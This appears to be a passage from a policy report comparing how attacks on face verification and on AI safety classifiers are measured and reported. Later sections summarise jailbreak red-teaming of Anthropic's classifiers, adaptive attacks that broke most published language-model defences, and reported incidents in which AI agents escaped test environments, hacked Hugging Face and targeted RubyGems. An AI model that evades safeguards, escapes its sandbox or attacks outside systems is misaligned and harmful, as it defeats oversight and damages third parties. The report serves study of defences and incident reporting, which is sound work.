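The first test also measured how well 12 systems could tell 1,000 real American licences and identity cards from 1,000 fakes. Biometric Update's *DHS S&T invites applications for ID document authenticity track of RIVR* reports that the task had proved a major challenge and that the department never released the full results, saying only that the test had given companies "clear targets for improvement".

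In the second test, the department did publish the document results, again under aliases. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that five of the seven systems accepted too many fakes and four rejected too many genuine documents. One rejected more than 97% of the genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of the fakes. The best system belonged to Microblink, and Microblink (2026) identified itself as the only vendor to meet every threshold.

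The published results weaken the argument that the first set had to stay private because it was embarrassing to the industry. There could have been a security reason. Biometric Update reports that accuracy in the first test depended on which state had issued the document, so detailed results might have helped forgers choose which state's licence to copy. The second test used documents from only two states, Maryland and California, which would reduce that risk, though the department has not given this as its reason.

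The private results still influenced public rules. The department recommended choosing document checkers with error rates below 10%, and Biometric Update reports that NIST built this recommendation into its Digital Identity Guidelines. At least two of the seven systems in the second test accepted more than 10% of the fakes. Outsiders can't tell whether systems in the first test could have met a stricter limit, because they don't have the data.

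### The case for secrecy

NIST planned to keep its attack types secret because the data were sensitive and because developers who knew the types would tune their detectors to them instead of making software that also catches unfamiliar attacks. Ngan and colleagues add that attackers "don't advertise their methods" either. The Bologna morph detector's results support this reasoning. It did well only on digital morphs made with its own group's published method, a narrow skill that a test with announced methods would have rewarded.

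NIST later described three of the nine types: prints and screens, flexible silicone masks, and ordinary protective masks. It withheld the other six because few developers could detect them well. Naming an attack that defeats most products would help criminals immediately, but developers might need months to respond.

Secrecy gives limited protection because all nine attack types are publicly documented. Of the five types that NIST used to test impersonation, it described two and withheld three. An attacker who picked one of these at random would have a 60% chance of choosing a withheld type, and NIST's disclosure improves those odds by showing which two to avoid. Secrecy therefore helps most against someone who gets a single try, such as a traveller at a gate, and least against an agent who can submit hundreds of remote applications.

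This secrecy also hurts buyers. A bank may read that the best detector missed 13% of "type 4" attacks, but without a description of the attack it can't check whether its own product has the same weakness or tell staff what to look for. NIST could give the descriptions confidentially to agencies and customers who run their own tests, with little loss of security.

A passport office that explains exactly how it caught a morph may teach other criminals something. If it reports only that it found 12 morphs among 400,000 applications, they learn very little, though a suspiciously low number might encourage them. The fear of instructing criminals is a good reason to withhold detection methods, but institutions shouldn't be able to use it to withhold totals.

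### Payment fraud

Banks' legal duty to report fraud covers payments, not attacks on identity checks. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, payment firms send fraud statistics to national authorities, which pass on totals to the European Central Bank and the European Banking Authority twice a year. Britain adopted the directive's fraud reporting into its own law in 2017, while it was still an EU member, and firms there report to the Financial Conduct Authority.

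The EBA guidelines count only transactions that have been initiated and executed, so a mask attack that a liveness detector stops does not appear in the statistics. The Paypers' *Fraud reporting requirements under PSD2* confirms that firms needn't report near misses. A revision of the guidelines also removed fraud in which the payer is the fraudster, according to Finextra's *EBA revises final guidelines on fraud reporting under PSD2*. If an impostor opens an account in somebody else's name, takes out a loan and spends it, the payer is the fraudster, so these payments are apparently outside the statistics too.

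On 29 October 2026, the Council of the EU adopted replacement rules by 27 votes to 0 (Berryman 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). According to *Ue*, a report by the news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, the new regulation will apply in stages from 18 to 21 months after its publication in the Official Journal. The existing rules will therefore continue until at least late April 2028.

A bank could meet all its reporting duties without publishing a count of attempts to fool its face verification, which largely explains why such reports from banks are missing. Some banks may also keep quiet about successful attacks, but the fraud statistics can't show whether they do.

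### Exploited weaknesses in products

The newest duty applies to manufacturers. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required them to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting in connected products sold in the EU (*CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet*, 2026, from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency). The reporting platform opened the same day, according to *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting* (2026), an independent guide from cyberresilienceact.eu. *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that companies had mostly shared such information voluntarily until then.

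The Act clearly covers some face verification products. *Annex I Important Products with Digital Elements* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) lists biometric readers and authentication software among the "important" products. According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

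It is less clear whether a mask that fools a phone counts as an actively exploited vulnerability. Under ENISA's definition, somebody must have reliable evidence that an attacker with malicious intent used the weakness against a system whose owner had not agreed to it. A consumer organisation that unlocks 133 phones with photos is not a malicious actor, so its tests don't trigger the reporting duty. A thief who unlocks a phone with a photo might, if the manufacturer hears about it. But the manufacturer could reply that every face matcher has a known error rate and that one successful photo is an expected error, not a vulnerability. Regulators have good reason to reject this argument for a phone that a photo opens repeatedly, but it is harder to dismiss for a detector that lets through one expert mask in 50.

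The duty has other gaps:

- It doesn't extend to vulnerabilities whose exploitation the manufacturer already knew about before 11 September 2026.
- It falls on manufacturers, who may never hear about attacks on a bank or border agency that uses their product.
- The reporting form asks about the weakness, its severity and the remedy, but has no field for the number of attacks. One thief and 10,000 thieves using the same weakness could each produce one report.

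The reports go to a national cybersecurity team and to ENISA, not to the public. The national team can delay sharing a report with other countries if doing so would create a greater risk. ENISA must write a trend report every two years, the first by September 2028, and add vulnerabilities to a European database once they are fixed.

Telling authorities about a problem quickly and others later addresses much of the argument for secrecy. This suits software that a company can repair in weeks. But no update can remove a morph from a valid passport, which may last ten years, so a rule that delayed disclosure until the problem was fixed could keep a morphing case private for a decade.

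The two sets of EU rules leave most attacks on face verification uncounted:

| Event | Payment-fraud statistics | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| A liveness check stops a mask at account opening | no | voluntary at most |
| A thief opens a phone with a photo and makes a payment | yes, as a fraudulent payment | perhaps, if the manufacturer learns of it |
| An impostor opens an account and spends a loan | apparently not | perhaps, if the manufacturer learns of it |
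| Two people cross borders on one morphed passport | no | probably not |

The case in the last row is the hardest to fix through product law, because the passport is genuine, the gate works as its manufacturer intended, and the weak point is the passport office's procedure for accepting photos. Only a duty on passport and border agencies would cover it.

### The AI Act and the American guidelines

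The EU's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties, including ongoing monitoring, on systems it classes as high-risk. Most face verification is exempt from these duties because the high-risk list excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. Statewatch's *Annex I* reproduces the clause, and the European Commission's *Biometrics* gives unlocking a smartphone and logging in to a bank account as examples outside the list.

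According to the European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management*, software that looks for morphs while verifying a travel document falls outside the high-risk category for border control. The same kind of software is high-risk if an authority uses it to help decide on a visa, a residence permit or an asylum claim. A consulate could therefore have duties when using a morph detector that an airport using the same detector doesn't have.

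These classifications come from the Commission's draft guidelines, which were open for comment until 23 June 2026 and will not be binding even when final, according to Gowling WLG's *Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems under Article 6*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that a 2026 amendment moved the date for high-risk systems of this kind from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, which gives the consulate more time.

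Some vendors use the exemption as a selling point. ID-Pal, which sells identity checks, tells customers in *The EU AI Act’s Invisible Clause* that it saves organisations millions of euros. The exemption is reasonable in that verifying a willing customer is less intrusive than searching a crowd for a face. But the lawmakers sorted systems by the harm they might do to the people they scan, while a morph or a mask harms someone else, such as an account holder or a state. Attacks on a system can therefore still need to be counted even if the Act treats the system as low-risk.

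The American guidelines set limits on error rates, which a provider can meet in a laboratory without publishing anything about attacks on its live service. The limits help a government department choose a product, but the department can't use them to learn whether fraudsters have since found a way around that product.

### Asking the victims

For ordinary identity fraud, researchers can estimate how much goes unreported by surveying a random sample of the public. If 1,000 respondents say someone misused their identity and 200 of them told the police, the police figure is probably about a fifth of the total. The estimate depends on respondents knowing about the fraud and remembering it correctly.

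Surveying victims works fairly well when a thief uses a victim's phone to empty their account, because the victim will usually notice the missing money. It works badly for attacks on the identity check itself. Someone whose stolen photo was used to open an account may not find out for years, and even then wouldn't know whether the impostor had used a mask, an injected video or a forged licence. When two people share a morphed passport, both are accomplices, so there is no victim to survey. The same may be true of many Australian visa cases, where the applicant may have paid the agent.

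Banks could get closer to an answer by re-checking a random sample of recently opened accounts, for example by asking the holders to appear in person. They would need to look into the holders who don't come as carefully as those who do.

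## How far the record carries over to other AI systems

Companies that offer large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also use detectors. A misuse classifier scores each conversation, and if the score passes a threshold, the company blocks the answer or alerts its staff. Some users reword a forbidden request until they get an answer, and the companies have reasons not to disclose this. The parallel with face verification seems close, and there is now enough evidence from language models to test it.

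### Thresholds around a chatbot

Anthropic has published figures for classifiers that protect its Claude models against jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get answers that the developer has tried to prevent, in this case about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the first version made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of 5,000 ordinary conversations and increased computation by 23.7%. That is only 19 extra refusals, so the true rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 0.6%.

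Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They ran it on live traffic without acting on its verdicts, and it flagged 0.05% of that traffic. It used a fortieth of the computing of an intermediate design, which had used about 50% more than the first version, so it uses roughly 4% as much as the first version. Much of the saving comes from screening everything with a detector that needs little computing and passing only suspicious exchanges to a better detector that needs more. In one version, about 10% of traffic reached the second detector.

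To test the classifiers, Anthropic paid outside testers to look for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it works on more than five of the eight. They set each system to refuse 0.1% of the chats in a public collection, much as NIST compares morph detectors at the same false alarm rate.

| System | Queries by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries |
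|---|---|---|---|
| First version, separate checks on questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 9 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 9 |

The second system seems to have halved the rate, but the evidence is weak, because a system no better than the first would still have had two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about 25% of the time. The third system is harder to compare because it was tested with different questions and a different payment scheme.

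The final system did best. No tester found a method that got highly detailed answers to all eight questions in more than 1,700 hours. If every hour had the same independent chance of producing one, this result would still be compatible with one success every 570 hours, or less than four weeks' work for a team of four. Paid testers of the two-stage version had not found such a method either, but experts working outside the payment scheme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A criminal may also need an answer to only one question.

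These figures show an operator that honest users lose at most 0.05% of their answers, because that 0.05% includes any real attacks the system flagged. Anthropic measured it on its own traffic, just as a passport office should test on its own photos. The figures also give the cost and a rough idea of how much effort an attack takes. An operator can't tell from them how many people attempt an attack or how many of the flags are real.

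A passport office has to limit its alarms to what its staff can investigate. A classifier that blocks answers automatically has no such limit, so the company running it can set the threshold according to how many customers it is willing to annoy. But if nobody investigates the refusals, the company doesn't learn whether they were right.

### When the yardstick is another classifier

Anthropic also uses a monitor that alerts people. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude is given a short instruction after each response to rate the safety of the conversation, including a priority score so reviewers can start with the worst cases. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

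The monitor's 78% is very close to the leading morph detector's 72% at the same false alarm rate, but the two figures measure different things. NIST knows which of its photos are morphs, because it made or collected them as morphs. Zhang and colleagues measured the monitor against a stronger classifier, which can itself miss harmful conversations. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful conversations and the stronger classifier flags 600 of them. The monitor catches 468 of those 600, and could catch any number of the other 400, so its real detection rate could be anywhere from 47% to 87%.

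The stronger classifier, which is the reference in the published comparison, does miss some misuse. Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. If the stronger classifier had passed any of those conversations, the comparison would count the method's flags on them as false alarms. Australia's visa staff had the same difficulty when they could not be certain that suspicious selfies were morphs.

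### Published defences under adaptive attack

In the face studies covered here, nobody attacked the same detector first with ordinary images and then with optimised ones, so the effect of adaptation was hard to isolate. Researchers have made that comparison for language model defences.

The view that a test of a defence is convincing only if the attacker knows how the defence works and adapts the attack to it comes from work on image recognition. Athalye and colleagues (2018) and Tramèr and colleagues (2020), among others, found that variants of known, simple attacks could break defences published at leading conferences.

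Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that researchers forgot this lesson when they turned to language models. Many tested new defences on a fixed list of old attacks, or ran a general-purpose attack program without adjusting it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences with methods chosen for each one, and ran an online competition with more than 500 participants.

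Most of the 12 defences had originally let through almost no attacks, but most failed more than 90% of the time against adaptive attackers. For two of them, both kinds of test used the same benchmark, and the attack success rate rose from as low as 1% with fixed attacks to above 95% with adaptive ones. The human competitors succeeded in every scenario where all the fixed attacks had failed.

This is stronger evidence than anything in the face record that a good score on a fixed test can mean very little. However, Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. They also attacked each defence in isolation, whereas a company can use several at once. Their success rates therefore can't predict how often real users would get past a commercial product. The hours and queries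 in Anthropic's tests come closer to measuring the effort required, but Anthropic ran those tests on its own system.

Attacks that get past a classifier can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues gave a Claude model difficult science questions, which it answered correctly 74% of the time. Under two kinds of attack that evaded the first version of the classifiers, it scored 32% and 49%. Someone who optimises a face image to fool both a matcher and a liveness detector faces a similar trade-off. But the difference between the two attacks is a bad sign for the defender, since an attacker can keep looking for methods that lower the score less.

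### What AI developers have to report

Passport offices have no general duty to report morphs, and banks' fraud statistics leave out most attacks on identity checks. But developers of the most capable AI models have reporting duties in the EU and some American states. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* explains that the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit, summarises the deadlines, which are set out in a voluntary code of practice. The National Law Review describes what California's law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), covers.

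| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What developers must report | "serious incidents" | "critical safety incidents", such as loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls |
| Deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
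| Follow-up | updates every four weeks, final report within 60 days of resolution | developers may amend their reports |

California's emergency services office runs a confidential portal for these reports, and members of the public can also use it, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The office must publish anonymised totals every year from January 2027, according to the law firm ZwillGen, so there is no official count until then.

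SB 53 is partly a way of gathering evidence. In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue that governments have to act before they know much about the risks, and that the law helps by making companies disclose what they know. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

A jailbreak that extracts dangerous instructions but causes no known injury seems to fall outside SB 53's definition. If so, the law would not cover most successful attacks on a misuse classifier, just as the payment rules do not cover a mask that a liveness check stops.

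### What has come to light

Most of the known incidents involve models that misbehaved, not criminals who got past a safeguard, so they provide evidence about reporting but little about attackers. In the most prominent one, in July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' cybersecurity skills when they got out of the test environment and broke into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*).

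OpenAI disclosed the breach to the public and to the EU's AI Office. Californian officials said it did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Bastians and Herbosch argue that the breach was reportable under the EU's rules but that future incidents may not be. So a serious, well-documented event counted under one law but not the other, much as the number of known morphs depends on who is counting and how they define a morph.

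According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI sent the AI Office no formal report on two incidents involving its agents. Independent security researchers revealed in September that the agents had targeted RubyGems, a public software registry, in May. In the other incident, the agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. OpenAI said that its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit a security flaw. The Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it, so the missing reports don't prove a breach.

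GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators and the companies involved, rather than through the reporting systems. The brief recommends that reporting duties cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use, and that outsiders investigate the serious ones.

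Governments have reacted faster to hacking by AI systems than they did to morphing. The AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked other firms, although lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, calling it "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI had asked the state in August to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). In November the state published recommendations that include wider incident reporting and independent testing. The announcement mentions "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading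 AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

One reason for the speed is probably that a hacked company is a victim with its own records and a motive to complain. Two people who share a morphed passport won't complain, and a user who quietly extracts weapons instructions from a chatbot is unlikely to either.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A face matcher decides whether two images show the same person, and in a test the right answer is known. Whether a chatbot's answer is harmful can depend on who asked, what they already knew and what they do next. To deal with this, Cunningham and colleagues had language models grade each answer against a list of points, and counted an answer as harmful if it earned at least half the score of an answer from a model without safeguards. With a threshold of a third, they would probably have counted more vulnerabilities in the same classifiers.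 Their eight questions covered only one field. A misuse monitor may also have to handle fraud, malware and harassment, so a list of attack types like the one ISO/IEC uses would be much longer and would never be complete.

Attempts also take far less time. At nine high-risk vulnerabilities per million queries, a tester finds one about every 110,000 queries. Someone holding artefacts up to a camera at one a minute would need more than 1,800 hours, about a working year, to make that many attempts. A program could send the same number of queries in a day if the provider allowed it. This speed helps testers as well as attackers. The three systems in the table received about 1.5 million queries between them, while the first Homeland Security test of liveness detection included about 1,200 attacks.

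A passport gate also has a second source of evidence about the person, such as fingerprints on the chip or an officer who can ask questions. A chatbot provider can run several classifiers, but they all take the same text as input, so an attack that gets past one may well get past the others.

An AI provider can log queries, search old conversations for a newly found attack, and change the defence for all users at once, because every query passes through its own computers. A passport office cannot do this for a morph in a valid passport. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that, after a jailbreak led to US export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 came back with a new classifier that blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases".

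Even so, the 99% applies to one known technique, and the Bologna morph detector also did very well on the one method it was trained on. Logs help only if someone can recognise misuse in them. A provider can't take back an answer it has already given, and once users have downloaded a model and run it themselves, the provider can't log its use or update it.

### Does the analogy mislead?

Someone could conclude from these differences that face verification is the wrong model for other AI systems, and Nasr and colleagues make part of this case. They write that researchers approached attacks on language models as if they were attacks on image recognition, where automated methods that needed little computation worked better than any attack a person could devise. On language models, those methods were slow, needed a lot of computation and were less effective than expert humans working by trial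 and error. A developer who generalised from the printed-glasses attacks to chatbots might run an automated attack, see it fail and wrongly conclude that the defence was sound.

But Nasr and colleagues don't reject the whole comparison. They describe jailbreaks as instances of the same problems that researchers have studied in other machine learning systems for a decade, and they complain that people copied the tools and forgot the principle. The objection also applies mainly to the laboratory work on optimised patterns. The agents who adjusted their pictures until Australia's visa app accepted them used human trial and error, so their methods are a better guide to jailbreaking.

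### Lessons that survive the differences

The specific numbers don't transfer. Limits such as NIST's 7% for liveness attacks are meant for an attacker who holds up an object and gets only a few tries. They would be far too loose for a system that anyone can query thousands of times. Supervised capture doesn't transfer either, because no official can watch a user type. The nearest equivalent is to offer risky capabilities only to customers whose identity and purpose the provider has checked.

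The case for testing with attackers who adapt is stronger for language models than for faces, because attempts are easier to make and researchers have measured the effect of adaptation directly. Both fields have separately begun to report how long testers spent attacking a system. The laboratory that tested iProov's defence against injected video spent 40 days without finding a way in, and Anthropic's testers spent 1,700 hours. Time is a better measure than a miss rate when the attacker chooses the attacks. But its significance depends on the testers' skill and tools, so a developer should publish those alongside the hours and let outsiders try as well.

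Checking a random sample of what the detector passed is also worth copying, and it is much easier for a chatbot provider than for a border agency, because the provider already has the conversations and does not have to stop anyone in a queue. Reviewers would disagree about some conversations, and reading them raises privacy problems that comparing two passport photos does not. But without such a sample, a provider that sees fewer alarms after an update can't tell whether misuse fell or the classifier missed more of it.

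The argument about secrecy carries over, except that AI providers have less reason to delay disclosure for long. Publishing how a jailbreak works helps other attackers, as publishing a morphing method does, but a provider can usually block a known technique quickly. California's yearly totals will be a start, but they would be more useful if developers also reported how much activity they had reviewed to find the incidents, just as the count of 40 Slovenian morphs means little without the number of passports checked.
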